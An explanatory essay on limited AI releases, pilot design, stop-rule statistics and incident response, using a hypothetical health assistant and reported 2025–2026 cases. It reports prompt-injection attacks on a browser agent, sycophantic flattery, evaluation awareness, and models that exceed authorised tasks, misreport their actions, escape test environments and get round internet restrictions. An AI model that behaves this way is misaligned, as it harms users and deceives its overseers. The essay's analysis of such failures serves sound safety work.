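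Automated monitoring can be less intrusive than having people read users' conversations. OpenAI says it uses "privacy-preserving monitors" on health conversations, and that the share of responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. But unless someone reads some of those conversations, nobody can tell how many problems the monitors miss. The developer can first check its automated grader on invented conversations, then read real ones only from volunteers who have agreed. It should also tell volunteers beforehand what a reviewer will do if a conversation shows that someone is in immediate danger.

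## What can a limited release show that earlier tests cannot?

In a limited release, unlike in replays and simulations, people with real symptoms read the health assistant's answers and act on them. Evidence from real use becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the output of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, included suspicion of a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

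However, developers limit releases for several reasons, and some limited releases reveal very little about ordinary users.

### Volunteers, random users and vetted customers

Volunteers can explain why an answer failed. Suppose a parent asks about a newborn's fever and the assistant tells her to go to hospital, but she waits until morning. A doctor reading the transcript would approve the answer. When the developer calls her, she explains that the advice came in the fourth paragraph, after a long account of what causes fevers, and she had stopped reading by then. An automated audit would probably have missed this fault, because a simulated parent reads every word.

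An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the model. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update this way.

A/B tests work best for common outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false refusals from 2% to 3%, the health assistant's developer needs about 3,800 high-stakes health conversations with each version, which 2% of users would produce in a month. To have the same chance of detecting that serious failures have doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, it needs about 23,500 with each version. By then the new version would have given about 47 dangerous answers. The developer also learns little about why a failure happened, because most of these users don't know they are in a test and have no particular reason to report problems.

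A developer may also limit a release to keep a dangerous capability away from people who might misuse it, and the European Code of Practice lists staged access among its protections. The developer then picks customers it trusts, such as the security teams of banks and hospitals. These customers are the least likely to misuse the model, and they don't use it the way the public will, so they could work with it for a year without asking about a newborn's fever.

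### Three restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws, and has never opened it to the public. The model launched on April 7, 2026 as a gated research preview, with priority for defensive cybersecurity, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as deprecated since June 9, meaning it still works but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has not yet announced a retirement date.

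Access to its successors is still limited. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. At the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). So restricted access to Mythos has become a lasting arrangement for certain customers rather than a step towards full release.

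GPT-5.6 Sol went from restricted to public access in 13 days, from its preview on June 26 to its opening to ChatGPT users on July 9, which Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that it didn't want this to become the long-term default. NDTV Profit reported that there would be 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, and 20 organisations can tell it a good deal about that. But they used the model through Codex and the API (the interface for programmers), so the preview provided no direct evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT.

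Google followed a similar timetable with Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30 it gave the model to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it would gather testers' feedback before making it widely available, The Standard reported. The experts came from its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Only approved teams within each organisation could use Argon, and they could not share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a paid subscription, and free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers,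 businesses, and paid users*.

In a 13-day preview, a few security teams can discover that a filter blocks their normal work, and they may find a way round it. Their use can't show how the model treats teenagers or worried parents, so a developer that cites the preview as general evidence of safety is claiming too much.

Restricting a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and said he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

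### Who takes part and what they may do

People who volunteer to test an unfinished assistant are probably more interested in technology than later users and more used to its mistakes. They may check the assistant's advice elsewhere. Some will invent an emergency to see how it responds.

These differences can hide a serious problem. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.5% of high-stakes health conversations with people who find it hard to describe symptoms in writing, and in 0.05% of such conversations with everyone else. If the first group accounts for 2% of the volunteers' high-stakes health conversations, the overall failure rate in the programme is about 0.06%, well within the limit. If that group accounts for 20% after full release, the rate rises to 0.14%, which is over the limit, even though the assistant has not changed.

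The developer can weight the results to match later users, but only if enough of the under-represented people take part. Here they account for 2% of the programme's 2,000 health conversations, or 40. Even if all 40 go well, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for that group is about 7%. It would be better to recruit more of these people from the start, perhaps through clinics or adult literacy classes, and then weight the results.

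Restricting what the model may do protects volunteers but also limits what the developer can learn from the release. If the assistant may not discuss children's doses during the programme, four weeks without a failure are no evidence that it handles them safely. The developer should keep a list of these restrictions and test each one separately before lifting it. Warnings have a similar effect, because a volunteer who has just read about possible errors will probably trust the assistant less than someone who finds it already installed on a new phone.

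A longer programme produces more conversations and also gives the developer time to see delayed harms and changes in how people use the assistant. Someone who starts taking a supplement on the assistant's advice may feel fine for a month before a problem appears. People mostly try things out in the first week, and may take longer to start asking the assistant instead of ringing a doctor. The developer can compare the first week with the last and contact volunteers again a month or two after the programme ends. It should also fix the end date beforehand, so that nobody can close the programme early while the results look good.

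### What the developer records

To investigate a bad answer, the developer has to know exactly what produced it, so the log should include the model version, its instructions, any search results and the conversation up to that point. It should also include the answers that a filter blocked. Otherwise, if the filter wrongly blocks an answer to a nurse's dosing question, the developer will have no record of it and will undercount false refusals.

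Counts from logs need some interpretation. Help Net Security reported that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. That is probably good for people doing legitimate work, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. But the number alone doesn't show how many blocks in either version were mistakes, or whether the newer filter let more misuse through. To find out, someone has to read a sample of both the blocked and the unblocked requests.

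Volunteers also need a way outside the conversation to report harm. Relatives and doctors should be able to use it too, since the person who followed the advice may be too ill to report it. Someone with the authority to close the programme should see serious reports the same day.

### Why ratings and complaints miss failures

Users can only report failures they notice. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a woman that a herbal remedy is safe to take with her contraceptive pill. She gives the answer a thumbs up because it was quick and clear. If she becomes pregnant three months later, she may never connect the pregnancy to that answer. A dangerous answer can even get a better rating than a safe one, because most people would rather hear that they don't need to go to hospital.

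If volunteers report one in ten serious failures, a model exactly at the limit, which fails about twice in the programme, would generate an expected 0.2 reports. The developer would have an 82% chance of receiving none. Even with a model ten times over the limit, the chance of receiving no reports would be about 14%.

The developer could learn more by sending each volunteer a short message three days after a high-stakes health conversation, asking what they did and how things turned out. With 2,000 such conversations in four weeks, that is about 70 messages a day. But people who came to harm may be less likely to answer, so doctors still need to read the conversations.

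### What volunteers can agree to

Volunteers can accept a risk to themselves if they understand it. Before they join, the developer should warn them that the assistant may give dangerous advice that sounds sensible. The developer should also tell them what it will log and how to leave.

A volunteer can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. When a parent asks about a newborn's fever, the baby bears most of the risk. When a care-home manager asks how to reorganise medicines, most of the risk falls on 40 residents who have never heard of the programme. To protect these people, the candidate has to meet its acceptance criterion before the first volunteer gets access. The developer could also forbid volunteers to use the assistant for patients in their care, but then it would learn nothing about those conversations. It would have to keep the ban after full release or test such conversations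 another way.

Consent is even weaker in an A/B test, because users have usually agreed only to general terms and don't know which version they are using. The test is easier to defend if the developer already has good evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one and only wants to confirm it.

### How many failures should stop the programme?

If the assistant's true rate of serious failures is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one among the programme's 2,000 high-stakes health conversations is

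$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

So the programme would probably reveal a problem of that size, provided someone reads the conversations, but it would probably miss a much rarer one. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the volunteers' 100,000 conversations, but it would happen about ten times a month after full release.

An acceptable model may well fail once or twice, so the developer shouldn't close the programme at the first serious failure of any kind. It should set the threshold at a number of failures that an acceptable model would rarely reach. The table gives the chances for several true failure rates, assuming doctors read all 2,000 conversations.

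| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 33% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 2 | 86% | 1.7% |
| 0.2% | 4 | 98% | 21% |
| 0.3% | 6 | 99.8% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

Stopping the release at six confirmed failures is defensible. Fewer than 2% of programmes whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would reach six failures, compared with about 5% that would reach five. Six is also the smallest count from which one could conclude, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above the limit.

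The stop rule can't replace the acceptance criterion, because a model with a failure rate of twice the limit would not trigger the rule almost four times in five. If the programme ends with five failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%, five times the limit, so the developer has no grounds for full release even though it never had to stop.

The rule also doesn't work if the developer counts complaints instead of reading conversations. If volunteers report one failure in ten, a model ten times over the limit would fail about 20 times but generate only about two reports, and it would reach six reports in less than 2% of programmes.

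The number of failures that should stop the programme depends on how long it runs. Over six weeks, a model at the limit would reach six failures about 8% of the time, so the developer would have to raise the threshold to eight to keep the chance of stopping such a model under 2%. A developer who wants an earlier warning could also stop after three failures in the first week, which would be about as unlikely at the limit as six in four weeks. Using both rules would halt up to about 3% of programmes in which the model is at the limit, which seems acceptable for catching a bad model three weeks sooner.

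For the gravest harms, the developer should stop at the first event. If the assistant tells a suicidal user how much of a drug would kill her, waiting for five more such answers could lead to five deaths. A single case is also good reason to suspect that the model gives such answers more often than the developer would tolerate. If the limit is one in a million conversations, a model that met it would have less than a 10% chance of giving even one such answer to the volunteers.

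The developer should apply this rule to the answer whether or not anyone comes to harm, because whether the user acts on it is partly luck. The developer can stop the release without rejecting the model for good, and the volunteers can go back to the old assistant while the developer investigates.

### The Claude in Chrome pilot

Anthropic ran a long feedback programme for its browser extension and published test results at several stages. In August 2025, it began letting 1,000 Max subscribers use Claude in Chrome, which could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for them. The main danger was prompt injection. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that, in 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards. In one successful attack, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

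Anthropic then improved the model's instructions, blocked certain categories of website, and began building classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The attacks' success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode that skipped many of the usual requests for approval. In the ordinary mode, Claude asked users before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, so they had a chance to stop some attacks.

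Anthropic chose testers from a waiting list and wanted people whose computers weren't critical to safety or otherwise sensitive. It blocked financial sites and advised users to avoid sites with medical, legal or other sensitive information. Before widening access, it wanted to learn about more kinds of attack and get attack success rates "much closer to zero". It didn't say how close, so this was an aim rather than an acceptance criterion, and nobody outside the company could check whether Anthropic had met it.

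### Was 11.2% too high for any release?

There is a strong case that Anthropic should have fixed this weakness in the laboratory first, since it already knew about it. The attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, six would give a better than even chance of at least one success. An attacker can also send the same malicious email to thousands of people at almost no cost. Stolen private messages cannot be taken back, and the people who wrote them never agreed to join a pilot.

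On the other side, the 11.2% figure was the success rate of deliberate attacks, and most web pages don't contain one. If 1 in 10,000 browsing sessions met an attack as good as those in the test, about 1 session in 90,000 would be successfully attacked. Users could also limit which sites Claude had access to. Anthropic argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce how people browse or how malicious content appears in practice, and that attackers constantly invent new methods. Other companies' browser agents were already emerging, so holding this one back wouldn't have kept people from using such tools.

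The case for a pilot is convincing for 1,000 informed users who could keep Claude away from sensitive sites, but it would have been a poor case for opening the extension to everyone.

Even so, the pilot was a poor way to measure how often attacks succeed. If each of the 1,000 users had 100 sessions, the same invented figures would give about ten attacks and one success in the entire pilot, and the user might not notice the successful one. A pilot of this size is better for learning what people ask a browser agent to do and which approval requests they click through without reading.

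### The later measurements

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic based that decision partly on a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

The success rates of 11.2% and 1.4% are not directly comparable, because the attacks had changed. The new test allows a fairer comparison. Against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, 10.7% of attacks succeeded with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards only lowered the rate to 7.6%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards. Anthropic added that even a 1% success rate meant "meaningful risk". In December it opened the extension to its other paid plans.

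In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the end of the trial phase, again for paying users, and reported results from two sets of attacks. No attack in the older set, which dated from the pilot, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic ran this test in Cowork, another product, so the result is only indirect evidence about the browser extension. It had also replaced the grader, because the old one was no longer available, and staff now checked successful attacks by hand. Anthropic then retired the test because every new model passed it.

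The newer set contained stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The table gives the main results from each stage.

| When | Attacks | Model | Without the safeguards under test | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
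| 2026 | Professional red-teamers | Opus 5, with 2026 safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how heavily the result depends on the choice of attacks. With the best safeguards of November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of the attacks in that month's test and 16.7% of those in the 2026 test, about twelve times the rate. The newest result of zero could also rise when attackers devise new methods, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target".

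A result of zero successful attacks is also stronger evidence when testers have tried more attacks, and not every model achieved it. With all safeguards on, 0.3% of the attacks that reached Fable 5 succeeded. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

Still, the evidence for general availability was much better than for the pilot. On the same hard attacks, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.5, and the newer safeguards stopped the attacks that got past the model.

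The pilot's contribution is less clear. Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks that comes partly from monitoring real use, so some of what it learned from users probably went into the defences. But its announcements report how test attacks fared, not how many users encountered a real attack or were harmed by one, so readers can't tell whether the pilot revealed anything that more red-teaming would have missed.

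Since general availability, Claude also acts without asking the user first when a classifier rates the action as safe, unless the user switches this off. During the pilot, autonomous mode was an experimental option, so people using the extension in its ordinary mode provided little evidence about what happens when nobody approves each step.

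## What happens when the signals disagree or a problem appears?

Tests, user ratings and expert opinion can conflict, and someone then has to decide which to trust. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company published a detailed account of its mistake.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and reviewed that model for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

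The table shows the usual stages of review in 2025 and how this update did.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
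| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

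OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. The company released the update because users who had tried the model liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the replies that users reported. When one person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the previous version.

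### Three separate faults

OpenAI had no acceptance criterion for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the written policy on how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but nobody checked the update against that rule before launch. Good scores on mathematics and malicious requests gave no evidence about sycophancy. A rough test would have taken little effort. The Model Spec also requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so testers could have asked each question as someone hoping for a particular answer and counted how often the model changed the facts to suit that person. If the old version did this 10% of the time and the new one 20%, asking each version 200 questions would have had about an 80% chance of revealing the difference.

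OpenAI also took users' approval as evidence that the update was fit to launch. Ratings tend to favor pleasing answers, and in this case they weren't an independent check. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The A/B test then counted thumbs again, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it. The company believes that the added signal and the other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

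OpenAI's remaining mistake was not deciding beforehand how much weight to give an expert's objection. "Slightly off" is vague, and the company would probably have released very few updates if every such remark had stopped a launch. But without a rule, it had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers at the last moment.

### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an opt-in alpha stage, and explain even subtle updates and their known limitations.

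The last of these is the easiest to see in later releases. OpenAI published a safety document for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, which included mental health tests and, for the first time, tests against its standards for teenagers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists documents for the October 2026 updates to two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

OpenAI has reported sycophancy tests less consistently. It reported one when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on deceiving users, hallucination and simulated mental health conversations, but no heading under safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy under another name, or without publishing the results.

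The opt-in alpha is even harder to find. Astra's alpha testers worked with its cyber abilities, so they could say little about whether ChatGPT flatters lonely people. OpenAI promised this stage only for "some cases", so omitting it doesn't break the promise.

Outsiders can't check most of the rest. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked what performance threshold the update had to meet and who had approved it. OpenAI doesn't answer those questions in either of its two accounts.

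### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorised tasks and misreported its actions, the strongest sign that behaviour can now block a launch. OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

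The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness", meaning it gave up less readily on difficult tasks. But it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI had to balance persistence against staying within bounds, which is hard because users want both.

This time OpenAI had tests for the fault, and before the planned public release it decided that the bad results outweighed the improvements. That looks like a better process than in 2025, but the circumstances were also very different. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three days before the Journal's report, OpenAI disclosed that another internal model had got round its internet restrictions during training. Releasing a model known to overstep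 its instructions would have been very hard to defend that week, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with the same results without such recent incidents.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly which two evaluations the model did worse on, what it scored, whether the company had set a limit beforehand, or who made the final decision. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it.

OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

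Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the results in the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to that summary, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. So OpenAI released a model that was worse than its public predecessor at one form of honest reporting, the general area in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may still be far better than the shelved GPT-6.1, but nobody outside the company can tell without GPT-6.1's scores.

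GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as evaluation awareness increases, so he interprets similar scores as a decline.

There is a little evidence that the model is more cautious about scope. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI tells developers the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructions that let the model make reversible assumptions and carry on, but have it check before doing anything destructive. How well the model stays within bounds will therefore depend partly on each developer's instructions.

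### Rules for conflicting evidence

A developer can decide before testing what will happen if the evidence conflicts. Four possible rules have different costs:

| Rule | Delay | False alarms | Pressure on the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed blocking test stops the launch | Until the developer fixes and retests the candidate | Common if there are many tests | Low on the day, but teams may lobby to make a test non-blocking |
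| A named person decides and records the reasons | Hours or days | Depends on the person | High, especially near a launch date |
| An expert's objection triggers a targeted test | Usually days | Common, but each costs only a test | Falls partly on the testers, who may keep quiet to avoid causing delay |
| The developer consults outside evaluators | Weeks, unless they already know the model | Depends on their access and methods | Lower, unless the evaluators depend on the developer's money |

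Giving every blocking test a veto is simple and hard to argue with, but it can reject good candidates. If there are 30 such tests and each wrongly fails a good candidate 2% of the time, a good candidate has a 45% chance of failing at least one. To reduce this risk, the developer can keep the list of blocking tests short or plan a larger repeat test for any narrow failure. A veto also does not catch a fault that nobody has tested for. If OpenAI had given a veto to every safety test it had in April 2025, it would still have released the GPT-4o update.

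Expert testers can help with those untested faults. Suppose a nurse who has spent two days with the health assistant says it is "too keen to reassure". The developer asks her for examples, and doctors write 200 conversations in which the user hopes to avoid hospital. Both the candidate and the current assistant answer them. If the candidate gives in to the user's hopes more often, the developer delays the launch. If testers object to 3 of 12 updates a year, and one objection in five is right, the developer loses perhaps three weeks a year and catches a real fault about every 20 months. Three weeks seems a small loss compared with what happened to GPT-4o.

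Some decisions will still need judgment, and it is better for a named person to make them than a meeting in which nobody is responsible. That person should write down the reasons for each decision and the strongest evidence against it, so that others can later check whether the person ignored that evidence or weighed it badly. The person shouldn't report to the head of the product, whose targets may depend on the launch.

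Outside evaluators can resist some of that pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch, and that it was talking to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet named a partner or set terms of access. Earlier access should reduce the delay, because evaluators would already know the model when a dispute arose. Funding the evaluators is the harder problem. Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years for embedded evaluators, although it says such funding should come from pooled or government sources.

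For the health assistant, a sensible arrangement would combine several of these rules. A failed blocking test would stop the launch, and an expert's objection would lead to a targeted test. The named person could stop a candidate that passed everything but could not approve one that failed a blocking test. This would make mistaken delays more likely than mistaken launches.

### Responding after release

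Once people are using a model, the developer can narrow access, change its instructions or filters, return to the previous version, or withdraw the model. Changing the instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, is often the quickest response, but it is easy to get wrong. Georgetown Law cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, saying that the GPT-4o update originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

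Going back to the previous version undoes every change, including the good ones. Suppose the new health assistant gives dangerous answers in 3% of the 5,000 monthly conversations about newborns' fevers, and in 0.5 per 1,000 of its other high-stakes health conversations. That is about 150 dangerous answers a month about newborns' fevers and 100 about everything else, which together exceed the limit of 200. If the old assistant gave dangerous answers in 3 per 1,000 high-stakes health conversations, returning to it would raise the total to about 600. The developer would do better to keep the new assistant and replace its answers about newborns' fevers with a fixed message telling parents to get medical help now, which would leave about 100 dangerous answers a month. This fix wouldn't work for sycophancy, which can affect almost any conversation and so can't be removed by blocking one topic.

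Withdrawal makes sense when there is no safe narrower version, or when nobody yet understands the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave this as a reason for caution when the company postponed an open model in July 2025.

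These responses work better if the developer has prepared them. It can keep the previous version ready to run, rehearse the switch and give someone on duty the authority to make it. The developer also has to act quickly once an alarm is raised. Mint reported that when an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training on September 20, 2026, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. At full release, the health assistant has about 6,700 high-stakes health conversations a day, so if it fails in 5 of every 1,000, each day of delay would lead to about 33 more dangerous answers.

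Changing the model also doesn't help people who have already taken its advice. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users about the harmful replies they might have received. The health assistant's developer should search its logs for similar answers and contact the users who received them, starting with anyone who may still be in danger.

### Making the failure a permanent test

A *regression test* checks whether an old fault has come back. Suppose doctors confirm that the assistant told the parent of a limp, sleepy newborn to wait until morning. The developer saves the whole conversation and reruns it 50 times on the same version. If the assistant fails 20 times, a later set of 50 runs with no failures is good evidence of a change. If it fails only once, a later set with no failures is weak evidence, because the unchanged model would get the same result more than a third of the time.

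The saved conversation is a poor test by itself, because further training can teach the model to handle that conversation and nothing else. The developer needs many different cases with the same underlying danger, such as a grandmother describing a baby who won't feed. Engineers can use some of these cases to fix the fault, but the developer should keep the rest for testing and hide them from anyone who trains the model. All rewordings of a case should go in the same group, or the test set will contain near copies of the training cases. If the repaired model passes all the training cases but fails 8 of 100 test cases, it has mostly learned the training cases.

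The test also needs the playful three-year-old with the same temperature, in case the fix makes the assistant send everyone to hospital. Each release should add new cases, because repeated attempts make the locked set less reliable too.

OpenAI built a test of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

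The two models ranked in the opposite order in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated environments, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other organisations' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in skill, since the institute counted completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. The rate dropped substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Even so, Astra's 0% score on a test modelled on one incident was poor evidence that it would stay in scope elsewhere.

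Readers can't interpret such a score without knowing whether the model trained on anything similar. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the system card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the test based on the incident related to training.

### When a fix means starting again

A full evaluation of the health assistant needs about 5,600 clean conversations, which take doctors roughly 470 hours to read, not counting edge-case tests. Nobody will want to repeat that after every repair, but some repairs require it.

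Any further training requires retesting the whole model, because it can change behaviour on subjects unrelated to the fault. OpenAI tested the parts of its April 2025 update individually, but combining them still produced a bad result. With GPT-6.2, it found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well and had to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests. A change to the general instructions also requires retesting, since it applies to every conversation. For example, an instruction to flatter users less might make the assistant curt with someone in crisis.

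A narrow filter needs much less testing. If it only replaces answers about newborns' fevers with a fixed message, other answers stay the same unless it triggers by mistake. The developer can keep its earlier results, have doctors check the message, and measure how often the filter misses a question about a newborn's fever or replaces an answer to a different question. If the filter instead passes the conversation to another model, the developer needs to evaluate that model on those conversations.

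When a developer returns to the previous version, that version's old results still hold unless they have since changed something around the model, such as the search tool.

In an emergency, the developer should make the change first and then evaluate it by a set deadline. For example, an emergency instruction could expire after two weeks unless it has passed the full set of tests by then. Someone outside the team that made the repair should decide whether it counts as narrow, because the team would save itself 470 hours of reading by deciding that it does.
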